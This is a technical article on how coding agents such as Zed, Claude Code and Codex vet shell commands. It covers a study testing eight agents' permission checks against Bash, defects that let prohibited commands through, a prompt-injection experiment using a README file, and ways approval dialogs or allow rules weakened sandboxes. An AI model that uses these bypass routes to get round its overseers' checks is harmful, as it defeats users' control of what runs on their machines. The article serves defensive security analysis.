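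Zed treats a redirection to a file as one more item that needs an allow rule. It makes an exception for `/dev/null`, a special file that discards everything programs write to it. Developers often send unwanted error messages there, and prompting them each time would annoy them without protecting anything.

### The cost to ordinary work

Developers use variables, loops and redirections constantly, and models have learned to do the same. A strict check will therefore stop a lot of harmless commands, and users who find it annoying may switch it off.

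A refusal need not interrupt the user. Zed rejects a line with a variable before opening a terminal, and sends the model an explanation with instructions to work out the value first or get it from the user. For `$HOME`, the model can usually write out the folder's path and try again. If it needs the output of another command, it can run that command first and copy the result. This takes an extra step or two but spares the user a prompt.

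The advice works badly for secrets. Developers often keep an access token in a variable so that it doesn't appear in the command. If the model has to replace the variable with its value, the token ends up in the conversation and perhaps in a log. A script that reads the variable itself avoids this, but a rule that permits the script also permits everything else the script does.

Zed's main exception is for users who have allowed everything. If the default for terminal commands is allow and there are no ask or deny patterns, Zed accepts variables and nested commands and applies only its built-in rules. This makes sense because the user has no rules that a command could evade. But if the user adds even one deny rule, Zed again refuses every line with a variable, because the variable might stand for the forbidden text. This gives users who are tired of refusals a reason to delete their last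 deny rule.

Zed also refuses more commands than Feldman's stated reason covers. His release note limits the refusal to users with active patterns, but his tests expect Zed to refuse a line with a variable even when there are no patterns and the default is to ask. If Zed asked instead, the user could read the line and judge it. Arguably, the user can't always predict the variable's value either, though that hardly matters with `echo $HOME`.

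Both products let users avoid repeated prompts for commands that the check can interpret. Zed's approval menu can create an allow rule from the current command. After approving `cargo build --release` this way, the user no longer gets prompts for `cargo build`, but still gets them for `cargo test`. Zed will not create such a rule for a script invoked by its path, because the script's contents could change.

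These suggested rules can be broader than they look. Feldman's tests show that Zed builds the rule from the program's name alone if an option comes directly after it. A user who permanently allows one `rm` command with an option could therefore allow nearly every later use of `rm`, which deletes files. The built-in rules would still block the worst cases.

Zed's settings also include a tester where users can try a command against their rules. According to Zed's documentation, a typo in a deny pattern may block legitimate actions. A typo that stops the pattern from matching anything is worse, because the user sees no sign that the pattern has failed. Zed catches this only when the pattern is not a valid regular expression, in which case it refuses every call to the affected tool until the user corrects the pattern.

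A strict parser matters less if a mistake can do only limited damage. Zed now runs the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox by default, which blocks network requests and writes outside the project. It also protects the `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's history and settings. Zed kept its permission rules alongside the sandbox. The sandbox can't distinguish wanted from unwanted deletions inside the project, so the rules still have to judge those commands correctly.

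## Eight agents compared with Bash: where the check and the shell disagree

Splitting a line and applying the strictest verdict is safe only if the check splits the line where Bash does. A vendor's documentation can't show that it does, and the vendor's tests cover only the cases its developers thought of. Li tested this from outside by giving the same commands to Bash and to the permission checks of eight coding agents, including Gemini CLI and Codex but not Zed. All eight agents allowed some commands whose effects broke the test policy.

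Security advisories are a poor substitute for such a test. Of the 171 advisories in Li's count, 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent that also runs shell commands behind an approval check. The other 58 cover ten better-known products, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. An advisory exists only if someone looked for a defect and someone published it, so OpenClaw's total may partly reflect how many people were looking.

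### Judging a command by its effects

Li's test program, ParseGap, passes each command to the vendor's own check, unmodified, and records the verdict. It separately runs the same text in GNU Bash 5.2, inside an isolated Linux container with no network and a freshly reset test project. Nothing restricts the command there, so ParseGap can record which programs start and which files change, both inside the project and in certain folders outside it.

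In the formal definition, *s* is the command text, Π is the policy, and σ is the state of the computer, which consists of the project's files, other files and the environment variables. Eff(*s*, σ) is the set of effects Bash produces when it runs *s* in state σ without restriction.

```
verdict:    δ(s) = rules(parse(s)), which is allow, ask or deny
active:     Eff(s, σ) contains at least one effect that Π prohibits
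violation:  s is active and δ(s) = allow
```

In words, a check commits a violation when it allows a command that really does something the policy prohibits.

The main policy in the study is read-only. It permits 18 programs for inspecting files and the system, such as `ls` and `cat`, six Git subcommands, and restricted use of `find` and `sed`. It prohibits starting any other program or making lasting changes to files. Under this policy `ls && date` is active, because Bash starts `date`, which is not a permitted program. A check commits a violation if it allows the line, but not if it asks or refuses.

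If a command is so malformed that Bash does nothing with it, allowing it is not a violation either. Li assembled 4,546 test commands in six sets, but 372 had no prohibited effect, so the results cover the remaining 4,174.

Li's definition of a violation excludes confidentiality, so a permitted program that reads a password file outside the project doesn't count as one. A developer who worries mainly about leaked keys should treat the counts as too low.

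### Three kinds of disagreement

Li sorts violations by where the check and the computer part ways. One command can show more than one kind.

The check can allow a line because it divides the text into commands differently from Bash. For example, it may find one call to `echo` where Bash runs `echo` and then a second program that the rules forbid.

Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral AI, share a tree-sitter grammar that has a mistake of this kind. In one situation the grammar folds a second command into the arguments of the first, so the syntax tree has no entry for the second command. Gemini CLI's high-priority deny rules and Mistral Vibe's deny rules and path checks therefore have nothing to match.

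Neither check falls back to *ask*, because the parsing appears to succeed. The fix belongs in the shared grammar, and both products then have to ship the corrected version.

**What a permitted program does with its arguments.** The check interprets every command and word as Bash does, but a program on the permitted list causes the prohibited effect itself. Inspection programs can sometimes write to a file named in their arguments, start a second program, or behave differently when the command sets a variable for them. Li also puts redirections under this heading.

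Li built 55 active cases of this kind from the programs' manual pages, and 18 of them start another program. Every product allowed some of the 55, from 9 in Continue to 47 in Qwen Code.

Better parsing doesn't fix this. An early version of ShellPlan, the replacement that Li proposes, had no rules about arguments and still permitted 32 of the 55. Mistral Vibe, which has hand-written guards for 15 programs, allowed 20. A guard that lists dangerous options allows any dangerous option missing from the list. A fail-closed check instead lists the options and the number of file names that each program may receive, and requires approval for anything else.

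**Which sandbox applies.** In this type of disagreement, the agent runs an approved command under weaker operating-system limits than the user chose, and the command does something the chosen limits would have prevented. Li tests for this by comparing the command's effects under both sets of limits, starting from the same state. The only instance was in Codex, where a matching allow rule also switched off the read-only sandbox.

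In all, Li found 17 separate causes, treating variants that exploit the same decision in the code as one:

| Cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The check and Bash parse the text differently | 7 |
| An allow rule overrides a verdict that it should not | 1 |
| The check overlooks the effect of arguments, variables or redirections | 5 |
| Approval weakens the sandbox, or a test for dangerous commands misses them | 2 |
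| A default setting for unattended runs permits too much | 2 |

Li counts the 15 causes in the first four rows as enforcement defects. The defaults in the last row are different because the products document them. They work as designed, though a user who hasn't read the documentation may not expect them.

### What each check allowed

These are the results under the read-only policy for four of the six sets. The published exploits come from security advisories. Li produced the unusual grammar by systematically combining Bash features, and the mutated commands by altering other test commands.

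| Product | Published exploits allowed (of 33) | Unusual grammar allowed (of 405) | Mutated commands allowed (of 2,685) | Program-argument cases allowed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 17 | 55.8% | 28.0% | 41 |
| Cline | 21 | 44.0% | 48.7% | 44 |
| Qwen Code | 21 | 54.6% | 30.4% | 47 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 4.0% | 6.9% | 41 |
| OpenCode | 10 | 3.7% | 10.3% | 41 |
| Continue | 2 | 3.7% | 3.9% | 9 |
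| Mistral Vibe | 4 | 1.5% | 3.9% | 20 |
| Codex | 7 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 39 |

The parsing method makes a large difference for commands with unusual grammar. Roo Code and Cline, which don't build a syntax tree, each allowed about half of these commands. Five of the six products that do build one allowed 4% or less.

Qwen Code is the exception. It also builds a syntax tree, and its check correctly detects certain constructs that need approval. But a user's allow rule for the command can turn the resulting *ask* into *allow*. Li attributes Qwen Code's high rate on published exploits to this defect, which probably also explains much of the result on unusual grammar. The fail-closed fix is to stop allow rules from overriding a check that has found something it can't verify as safe.

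Codex allowed only 3% of the unusual grammar cases but 39 of the 55 program-argument cases, almost as many as Roo Code did.

Li also reports that Roo Code, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code leave redirections to a file unguarded. For Gemini CLI, this conflicts with the confirmation prompt described in its documentation. The version or settings tested may explain the difference, but Li doesn't discuss it.

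The percentages are useful for comparing products on the same commands, but they don't measure the probability that an attack succeeds, because they depend on how many variants of each trick a set contains. The comparison is also less fair to Cline, which has no permitted list to configure, so Li could only run its standard check.

Another policy in the study combines a broad permitted list with a list of forbidden programs. Compared with the read-only policy, it raised the share of 968 attack templates that Qwen Code allowed from 43.3% to 87.0%, OpenCode's from 9.3% to 36.4%, Gemini CLI's from 4.2% to 22.3% and Codex's from 2.1% to 7.2%. Some of the increase is legitimate, because Li used the same commands throughout and the broader policy permits things that the read-only one prohibits. The increase is still consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for basing access on permission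 rather than exclusion.

### Interruptions and over-permission

A check that asked about everything would commit no violations, but nobody would use it. Li therefore also tested the checks under the read-only policy on 161 read-only commands, which they should allow, and 316 commands that are not read-only, which they should stop.

| Product | Read-only commands interrupted (of 161) | Other commands allowed (of 316) |
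|---|---|---|
| Cline (standard check) | 0 | 219 |
| Qwen Code | 3 | 53 |
| Roo Code | 4 | 12 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 39 |
| Continue | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 | 2 |
| Codex | 37 | 2 |

Products that interrupt less generally also allow more commands they should stop, but not always. Mistral Vibe interrupted nine fewer read-only commands than Codex and allowed the same number of commands it should have stopped. Roo Code did better than Continue and Gemini CLI on both measures, so those two could improve on one without getting worse on the other.

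Roo Code does well in this table, but in the previous one it allowed more than half of the commands with unusual grammar. The commands here contain no deliberate tricks, so a crude parser handles them well. These figures therefore matter most to developers worried about a model's accidental mistakes, while the earlier ones matter most to developers whose agents read text that an attacker may have written.

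An interruption rate of a few percent adds up because agents run so many commands. Trent (2026), in *One Prompt, Ten Commands*, reports data that the security company BeyondTrust collected from its customers' computers over four weeks. Coding agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt. If all ten were read-only commands like Li's, the rules in Codex would stop two or three per prompt, and Roo Code would stop about one for every four prompts.

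A Codex user may see fewer questions than that, because the figure reflects only the user's rules. Codex applies a general danger test to commands that no rule covers, and this test would have stopped none of the read-only commands. But it also rated 954 of the 968 attack templates as safe, which leaves the sandbox to contain them.

Li also tested six of the eight products by replaying 60 recorded sessions in which agents had worked on real software projects. In the 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, Codex interrupted 27% of the read-only steps, close to its 23% on the prepared commands. Continue interrupted 68% of the read-only steps across all 60 sessions (384 of 564), compared with 11% of the prepared commands.

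The same replay gives a more realistic picture of over-permission. This table leaves out harmless side effects, such as Git refreshing its own index file:

| Product | Commands allowed in the replay | Of these, prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 185 | 0 |
| Codex | 342 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI | 350 | 4 |
| Roo Code | 353 | 4 |
| OpenCode | 542 | 64 |
| Cline | 1,198 | 624 |

In all four cases in Codex, Gemini CLI and Roo Code, a permitted text-processing program edited a file in place. One explicit deny rule would have stopped them. Of OpenCode's 64 cases, 59 wrote text to a file through a redirection. Agents routinely do these things while fixing a bug, with no attacker involved, so a user who thinks a session is read-only may find changed files afterwards.

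### The complete products with a live model

A defective check does no harm if another part of the product stops the command, so Li ran all eight complete products, first with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna supplying the tool calls and then with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

The trials began with 28 controls for each model. Ten were harmless commands that should run, and 18 were commands that an explicit rule or the sandbox should stop. All 56 gave the expected result, so the checks were switched on and working, and a faulty installation can't explain later failures.

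Li then had each model request 46 commands that exploited the defects. The user's rules or the chosen mode should have prevented the effects of 33 of these commands, but the effects still occurred in 32 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 with DeepSeek. The other 13 commands used settings that permit the effect by default, and it occurred in all 13 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 10 with DeepSeek.

The checks accounted for few of the 13 trials in which nothing happened. In nine, DeepSeek made no shell call. In two, DeepSeek wrapped the test command inside another command, and Mistral Vibe stopped to ask about the wrapper. In the other two, Qwen Code blocked the same command, once with each model, under a separate rule about file edits.

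At least one prohibited effect occurred in each of the 16 combinations of product and model. In 14 of them, it occurred despite the configured restrictions. The other two combinations used Continue, which by default runs shell commands without asking when nobody is present.

These rates are high partly because the test commands came from defects Li had already found, and the prompts directly told the model to run them. The trials show that the failures can happen in the finished products, but not how often they happen in normal use or how often a real attacker would succeed.

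In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real attack, Li placed the instructions in a project's README file, which agents routinely read, and tested OpenCode and Roo Code. The attack worked in all nine trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in three of nine with DeepSeek. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the choice of model affects the risk even when the defect in the check is the same.

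The study leaves out closed-source products whose terms forbid automated benchmarking. Neither Claude Code nor Cursor is among the eight agents. Their absence is not evidence that their checks agree with Bash any better, and both appear in the advisory count. All the tests used Linux and Bash 5.2, so the results may not apply to PowerShell or other shells.

### Repairs since the study

Li reported the defects privately to the vendors and to the maintainers of the shared grammar on November 22, 2026. The usual 90-day repair period ends on February 20, 2027. Until then, the paper omits the exact text that triggers the unrepaired defects.

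OpenAI released Codex 0.172.0 two days after the report. oaoage's *Codex CLI 0.172.0* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release, does not list a fix for the sandbox defect, though two days would have been little time to make one.

A lack of announcements proves little about products still in development, because vendors often ship a fix before they describe the problem. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a hidden command could get past the approval check in Mistral Vibe. Mistral released the fix in version 2.25.4 on September 12, and the advisory followed a month later. Li tested version 3.1.4 and found the defect in the shared grammar, so repairing one parsing mistake had not removed the others.

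Two of the eight products, Roo Code and Continue, are unlikely to be fixed because their developers had archived them before Li sent the reports. Roo Code's last version dates from May 15, 2026. According to Cornelißen, people can still install and use it, but it no longer receives security updates. Users who let Roo Code auto-approve commands would be safer switching to a product that is still maintained.

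## Claude Code: commands too long or too malformed to check

Li's comparison leaves out Claude Code, but Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code on March 31, 2026, which let outside researchers read how its permission check handled commands with too many parts to examine. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) reports that complex compound commands had frozen the interface, so Anthropic capped the analysis at 50 subcommands and had Claude Code ask the user about any command with more.

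### The cap and its repair

The check needs a limit on how much text it examines because it runs before every shell command. A slow check delays all of the agent's work, and one very long line can stall the session. Text beyond the limit goes unexamined, but the check must still return a verdict on it.

SecurityWeek quotes a comment in the leaked code that describes asking the user as a "safe default — we can't prove safety, so we prompt". In April 2026, the security firm Adversa AI reported that Claude Code did not apply deny rules above the cap, so it asked the user to approve commands it should have refused.

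It is less clear when Anthropic fixed this. Notebookcheck's *Claude Code leak*, from April 7, reports that the leaked code already contained a newer parser that checked deny rules at any length, but the public version still used the old one. It says version 2.1.90, from April 1, probably fixed the problem. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix in that version for "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation", meaning that a deny rule became weaker when the check could not parse a command. That is the same kind of defect, but the entry is about PowerShell and doesn't mention the cap on Bash commands. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* says the newer parser was still missing from public builds.

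Under Anthropic's current documentation, a deny rule applies if any subcommand matches it, including one nested inside another command or a loop.

### When asking weakens a prohibition

The comment's reasoning works for permission but not for prohibition, because a single denied subcommand is enough to block the whole line. If a check stops after 50 of 120 subcommands, it can't establish *allow* or rule out *deny*, because any of the other 70 might lack permission or match a deny rule. Asking the user resolves the missing permission, but it also lets the user approve a command forbidden by a deny rule that the check never reached, like the developer who could approve a forbidden push.

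If no deny rule applies and an attentive person answers, the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. The person has to catch any command that a deny rule would have blocked, and most testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts missed the dangerous command. An unattended run that approves automatically would let every such command through. According to IT Brief, many production environments already rely on automatic approval and non-interactive modes.

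According to the same comment, 50 is generous because "legitimate user commands don't split that wide". But the model writes these commands, and it may be following instructions that an attacker left in the project. In Adversa's tests, Claude refused to run some obviously malicious commands, but Adversa warned that better-disguised instructions could get past the model too.

Anthropic has since fixed several other cases in which Claude Code asked the user about a command it should have refused. Version 2.1.98, on April 9, fixed a bug that turned deny rules into prompts for certain piped commands that also changed folder. Version 2.1.101, a day later, fixed a bug where a user's hook could override a deny rule by returning *ask*. Since a change on November 6, Claude Code also refuses a command that matches both an exact ask rule set for the session and a broader deny rule.

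These defects were in different parts of the program, which suggests that fixing each fallback separately is a poor strategy. Treating *ask* as a minimum would be safer. A fallback anywhere in the program could then turn *allow* into *ask*, but not *deny* into *ask*.

### Refuse, ask or scan first

Suppose a team allows its code formatter and denies `git push`. The model proposes one line with 120 subcommands, each formatting a file. In a second version, the last subcommand is `git push`.

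The times in this comparison are invented. Splitting the line takes 5 milliseconds, and fully analysing each subcommand takes another 20. Comparing one subcommand with one deny rule takes 0.01 milliseconds, and the team has ten deny rules. Analysing all 120 subcommands therefore takes 5 + 120 × 20 = 2,405 milliseconds, while checking them only against the deny rules takes 5 + 120 × 10 × 0.01 = 17 milliseconds.

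| Above 50 subcommands, the check will | Time | 120 formatting commands | 119 formatting commands and a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse everything anyway | 2,405 ms | allow | deny |
| Refuse | 5 ms | deny | deny |
| Ask | 5 ms | ask | ask |
| Scan for denied commands, then ask | 17 ms | ask | deny |

Asking without a scan is the only option that lets the user decide whether the push runs. The scan adds 12 milliseconds, too little to notice. It is fast because the check already has to split the line to count the subcommands, and the scan skips the slower work of working out what each permitted command would do.

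A match in the scan is enough to refuse the line, but the absence of a match doesn't show that the line is safe. Anthropic warns that a Bash deny rule doesn't match the same program invoked in a different form. After a clean scan, the check should therefore still ask or refuse. The scan also needs a limit of its own, since a line can be arbitrarily long, and above that limit the only sound verdict is to refuse:

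```
decide(line):
    if line is too long to scan:          return deny
    if any subcommand matches a deny rule: return deny
    if line has more than 50 subcommands: return ask
    return full_analysis(line)
```

Refusing every line above the cap is less strict than the table suggests. It blocks 120 harmless commands, but the check can instruct the model to split the line. Three lines of 40 subcommands take about 0.8 seconds each to analyse, so the total time is about the same as for the original line, but the interface never freezes for long. Every subcommand gets a full analysis, and if the third line contains the push, the check refuses that line without prompting the user.

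This takes three more tool calls than running the original line. Also, 80 files have already changed when the check refuses the third line, whereas refusing the original line would have left every file unchanged. That hardly matters for formatting, but it could for a database update. The model also has to preserve the logic of the original. If `&&` joined the commands, each was supposed to run only if the previous one succeeded, so the model must check each batch's result before sending the next.

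Claude Code already does something similar for certain dangerous deletions. In the mode that skips approval prompts, the desktop app and the VS Code extension used to ask the user about these deletions. Since October 22, they have refused the command immediately and given the model a hint about how to rewrite it. Anthropic says it made this change to keep unattended sessions going; a refusal can be less disruptive than a question when nobody is there to answer.

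Claude Code still has a length limit. It always prompts for approval of commands longer than 10,000 characters, because its analysis can't parse them. Anthropic mentions this in a list of exceptions for read-only commands, but doesn't say there whether a deny rule still blocks a command of that length. If a deny rule doesn't, the April problem remains at a higher threshold. A team can write a hook that inspects the full command text and blocks anything over a chosen length. It can also turn on `denyInsteadOfPrompting`, a setting from November 6 that refuses any call that would otherwise wait for approval. This setting closes the gap but also refuses many harmless commands.

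### Malformed commands

A short command can also be impossible to check. For example, `npm test &&` is missing the command that should follow `&&`. The model may have made a typo, or the check may have received only part of the intended command. In either case, an allow rule for `npm` commands isn't a good reason to approve the line.

Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* that since August 25 Claude Code has always required approval for commands that end in `&&` or `||`. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code treats such a line as unparseable and doesn't split it to look for matching allow rules. The documentation mentions only allow rules here, which suggests that deny rules still apply. If so, the design is sound, because a malformed command can't be approved automatically but can still be denied.

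Zed refuses unfinished lines like this outright, and there is a good case for doing so. Refusing a long line of formatting commands blocks legitimate work, but refusing an unfinished line does almost no harm because the model can correct it in one more step. A user who gets a prompt instead has to decide about a command that is visibly incomplete.

The argument for refusal is weaker when Bash would accept the command but the parser's grammar doesn't cover it. A refusal then blocks legitimate work, and the model may try several rewrites before one passes. A prompt lets the user approve the command instead, provided that no deny rule could apply.

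Rules can be malformed too. If the path in a deny or ask rule isn't a usable pattern, Claude Code still protects that exact path. An allow rule with an unusable pattern approves nothing. A mistake like this can therefore cause an extra prompt or leave similar paths unprotected, but it can't grant access.

Hooks are another source of bad input, because a hook can rewrite a tool call before it runs. Since October 14, Claude Code has validated rewritten calls the same way as calls from the model, and it denies any whose input the tool can't accept. Earlier in the year, it also didn't check rewrites by one type of hook against the deny rules, so a forbidden call could get through. Version 2.1.110 fixed that in April.

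### What the approver can see

Asking is only useful if the prompt shows what will run, and the commands that trigger this fallback are the hardest to read. If each of the 120 subcommands has about 30 characters, the line has 3,600 characters and fills 45 rows of a terminal 80 characters wide. Many terminal windows show only 24 rows. A command at the 10,000-character limit would fill 125 rows, or more than five screens.

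*Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes two fixes from August 6. Before the first, a command could be constructed so that the permission check missed parts of it and didn't apply the rules to them. Before the second, tabs or invisible characters could hide part of a command in the approval dialog, so even if the check correctly asked for approval, the user would approve something different from what ran. Ishikawa thinks the fixes matter most to teams that rely on the dialog to decide whether a Bash command may run.

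A dialog can prevent this by printing invisible characters as visible codes and wrapping long lines instead of cutting them off. The record of past commands needs similar care, since people use it to work out what an agent has done. In April, Anthropic fixed a bug that hid parts of some multi-line commands in Claude Code's transcript.

When the agent wanted to delete or replace a cell in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, Claude Code's approval dialog was supposed to show the cell's existing content. If Claude Code couldn't read the cell, it left the content out without explanation. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026), the dialog now gives the reason. This is better because the user knows that something is missing, but they still can't see what they would lose, so refusing would be safer unless there is a backup.

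On October 30, Anthropic went further and restricted approvals in Claude Code's `/permissions` screen, which lists recently blocked calls that a user can approve after the fact. Claude Code now refuses the approval if the user can't read the whole call, even if the only problem is that the terminal window is too short. The user has no sound basis for approving the part that doesn't fit, though the restriction may annoy someone with a small window. The changelog entry covers only this list, so the ordinary approval prompt may not have the same protection.

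In its ordinary prompt, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that the option would allow. Otherwise, a user who overlooked one subcommand in a long line could permit it in every later session. For a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each subcommand that needs approval, up to five, instead of one rule for the whole line.

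## OpenAI Codex: keeping approval separate from the sandbox

The checks described so far use a command's text to predict what the command will do, and all of them are sometimes wrong. OpenAI's Codex has a second defence, a sandbox, which doesn't depend on the text. The sandbox only helps if it stays on when the check is wrong. In November 2026, Li found that an allow rule in Codex could switch the sandbox off.

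### Two controls

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings. The sandbox mode limits what a command can access, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval.

Codex has three sandbox modes. In `read-only` mode, commands can't change files. In `workspace-write` mode, which Codex recommends for version-controlled folders, commands can write to the workspace and temporary folders, but by default can't use the network. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes these limits. The main approval policies are `on-request`, under which Codex asks for approval before it goes beyond the sandbox, and `never`, under which it doesn't ask.

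| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Edit inside the workspace | Edit outside the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | ask | ask |
| `read-only` | `never` | refuse | refuse |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | run | ask |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | run | refuse |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | run | run |

The `never` policy with `read-only` is the strictest combination in the table, because nobody can approve an exception.

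Even in `workspace-write` mode, a few folders in the workspace stay read-only, including `.git` and `.codex`, which holds a project's Codex settings. Zed protects `.git` because an agent could otherwise add Git hooks, which are scripts that run outside the sandbox the next time the developer uses Git. An agent that could edit `.codex` might loosen the settings for a later session.

The sandbox boundary also has to come from the user. In Codex 0.38.0 and earlier, a folder chosen by the model could become the boundary, according to GitLab's advisory database. Since version 0.39.0, Codex has based the boundary on the folder where the user started the session.

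OpenAI presents the sandbox as a way to reduce approval prompts as well as damage. Wiesen, an engineer who joined the Codex team in September 2025, recalls that Codex had no sandbox on Windows at the time, so users there had to approve nearly every command, even reads, or give Codex full access.

### From a proposed command to a running process

When the model proposes a shell command, Codex goes through these steps:

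1. It splits the line into separate commands if the line is simple enough. Otherwise it treats the whole line as a single call to the shell.
2. It compares each command with the user's rules. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule matches a command's opening words and returns `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. If several rules match, the strictest decision applies.
3. If no rule matches, Codex's general danger test and the approval policy determine whether it asks.
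4. Codex starts the command under the chosen sandbox mode, and the operating system enforces the limits.
5. If the command needs something the sandbox forbids, Codex can ask to run it outside the sandbox.

Shi's *Codex Source Dive (V)*, based on reading the source code, describes the same order: rules, approval policy, sandbox mode, then platform enforcement.

Suppose the model runs `npm install`, which downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs. The sandbox blocks the network, so the command can't finish. Under `on-request`, Codex asks for approval to go beyond the sandbox. Under `never`, the model has to continue without the download or report that it can't.

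The user can hand these requests to a reviewer, a separate Codex agent that judges whether an action should cross the boundary. If the reviewer crashes, times out or returns an answer Codex can't read, the action doesn't run. The reviewer sees only requests that already need approval. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, actions allowed inside the sandbox run without extra review.

An approval at this point can grant more than the user intends. A user who approves `npm install` is thinking about the network, but if the command runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox's limits on file access no longer apply either. Installing a package can run scripts that the package's author wrote, and those scripts could then write anywhere the user can.

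Zed's sandbox handles such requests more narrowly. The agent asks for a particular privilege, such as write access to one folder, and the user sees both the privilege and the reason for the request. Codex users can get a similar result by adding a folder to the writable list in their settings, which widens the sandbox without removing it.

### How Linux enforces the limits

On Linux, Codex uses Bubblewrap, which Zed also uses, and seccomp. Seccomp is a Linux feature that filters a process's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. To write to the disk, a program must request that the kernel open a file for writing, and the kernel can allow or deny the request.

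Bubblewrap starts the command in a namespace with its own view of the file system, where the whole disk can be read-only except for the workspace. If a program tries to write to the user's home folder, the kernel returns an error. The seccomp filter blocks network requests in a similar way.

A new process inherits these limits from the process that started it. For example, `npm test` might start Node, which runs a test script that starts another shell, which tries to change a file in the home folder. A text rule checks only `npm test`, before any of these processes exist. The kernel refuses the write when it happens, because the last shell has the same view of the disk as the first process. OpenAI also sets a flag that stops these processes from gaining extra privileges, for instance by starting a program that Linux would normally run with administrator rights.

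OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) explains that Codex looks for Bubblewrap, the program that sets up the sandbox, outside the current working folder so that a malicious project can't supply its own program under the same name. If Bubblewrap is missing, Codex uses a bundled helper, and it warns the user at startup if the helper can't create the namespace it needs.

### An allow rule that removes the sandbox

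Suppose a developer starts Codex in `read-only` mode. In this mode, Codex prompts for approval to run commands, so the developer writes allow rules for a few programs that normally only inspect files. One of these programs can also save its output to a file named in its arguments. The model proposes a command that uses this feature, and the allow rule matches because it checks only the first words of the command.

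A mistake like this shouldn't matter, because the read-only sandbox should block the write. But Li found that Codex 0.171.0 ran a line without a sandbox if every command in it matched an allow rule, even when the developer had chosen `read-only`.

Li tested the read-only sandbox both alone and in combination with allow rules for inspection programs:

| Test set | Lasting file changes with the sandbox alone | Commands allowed with the sandbox off |
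|---|---|---|
| Published exploits (33) | 0 | 7 |
| Program-argument cases (55) | 0 | 39 |
| Commands that change project files (28) | 0 | 15 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The first counts only lasting file changes, and some of the 55 program-argument cases start a second program instead, which a read-only sandbox doesn't necessarily prevent. Li derived the second column from the check's verdicts, without running every case in the complete product, but the live trials support it. Li had two models each request five such commands in Codex's read-only mode, and all ten had the prohibited effect. Codex didn't start Bubblewrap for any of them. In one case, a permitted text-processing program started a shell, which ran a program the rules explicitly forbade.

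Li classes this as a defect, but OpenAI documents at least part of it. OpenAI's page on rules defines `allow` as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting". OpenAI reasons that an exception for one command is often better than widening the sandbox for every command.

Running an allowed command outside the sandbox makes sense if the command can't work inside it, but an inspection program gains nothing from leaving. A developer who allows such a program probably just wants fewer prompts. Codex also saves a rule itself when a user adds a command to the allow list from the terminal interface, so that later runs can skip the prompt. The user may not realise that the rule also removes the sandbox for that command.

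The safer design is to treat permission to run a command and permission to run it without limits as two decisions:

```
coupled:
    if every command matches an allow rule:
        run(line, sandbox = none)

separate:
    if every command matches an allow rule:
        run(line, sandbox = the user's chosen mode)
    if the sandbox blocks an action:
        ask for that access, or stop
```

If approval also loosens the sandbox, one overly broad rule is enough to cause damage. Keeping them separate means the sandbox would also have to fail. Li also concludes that authorisation should never relax the operating system's limits. Users still need a way to approve real exceptions, but the request should name the extra access, and an ordinary allow rule shouldn't grant it.

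There is no sign yet that OpenAI has changed this, and Li treats the defect as unrepaired. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's notes, lists a related repair in version 0.170.0. Codex could previously lose sandbox restrictions when the user's permissions changed or when a session started a child session. Li tested a later version and still found the problem with allow rules, so that repair didn't fix it.

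For now, users who rely on read-only mode are safer without allow rules for inspection programs, even if that means more prompts. They should also check the rules Codex has saved for them. Rules that return `prompt` or `forbidden` don't have this problem.

### Stricter defaults and retired modes

OpenAI tightened other parts of the design during 2026, but one mode it retired was stricter than its replacement. On August 20, version 0.149.0 removed an approval policy called `untrusted`. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, quotes the release notes and the description of the code change. The old policy automatically ran only commands on a built-in list of safe reads and required approval for the rest. Its replacement, `on-request`, lets commands run inside the sandbox without approval. Users who switched therefore get fewer prompts in a writable workspace.

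The transition fails closed. If a settings file still contains `untrusted`, Codex refuses to start, so nobody silently ends up with a more permissive policy. The same change removed the built-in list of safe commands. In projects the user has marked as untrusted, Codex now asks about every command unless a rule allows it. This is stricter, but it gives users another reason to write allow rules, which is a problem as long as those rules also remove the sandbox.

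OpenAI also removed `--full-auto`, an option that combined `workspace-write` with no approval prompts. Users can still choose that combination, but they must now set the sandbox mode and the approval policy separately, which makes a careless choice a little less likely.

A more important change concerns paths that the sandbox can't evaluate, for example when a network folder is missing. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that the Linux and Windows sandboxes used to allow access to such paths and that version 0.150.0 blocks it. Codex already blocked it on macOS. This is the right fail-closed behaviour, but the evidence for this change is weaker than for the others. Vaughan cites a guide by Crosley, not OpenAI's release notes, and Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.150.0* (2026) doesn't list the change. Vaughan also says that the first matching rule applies, whereas OpenAI's documentation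 says the strictest one does.

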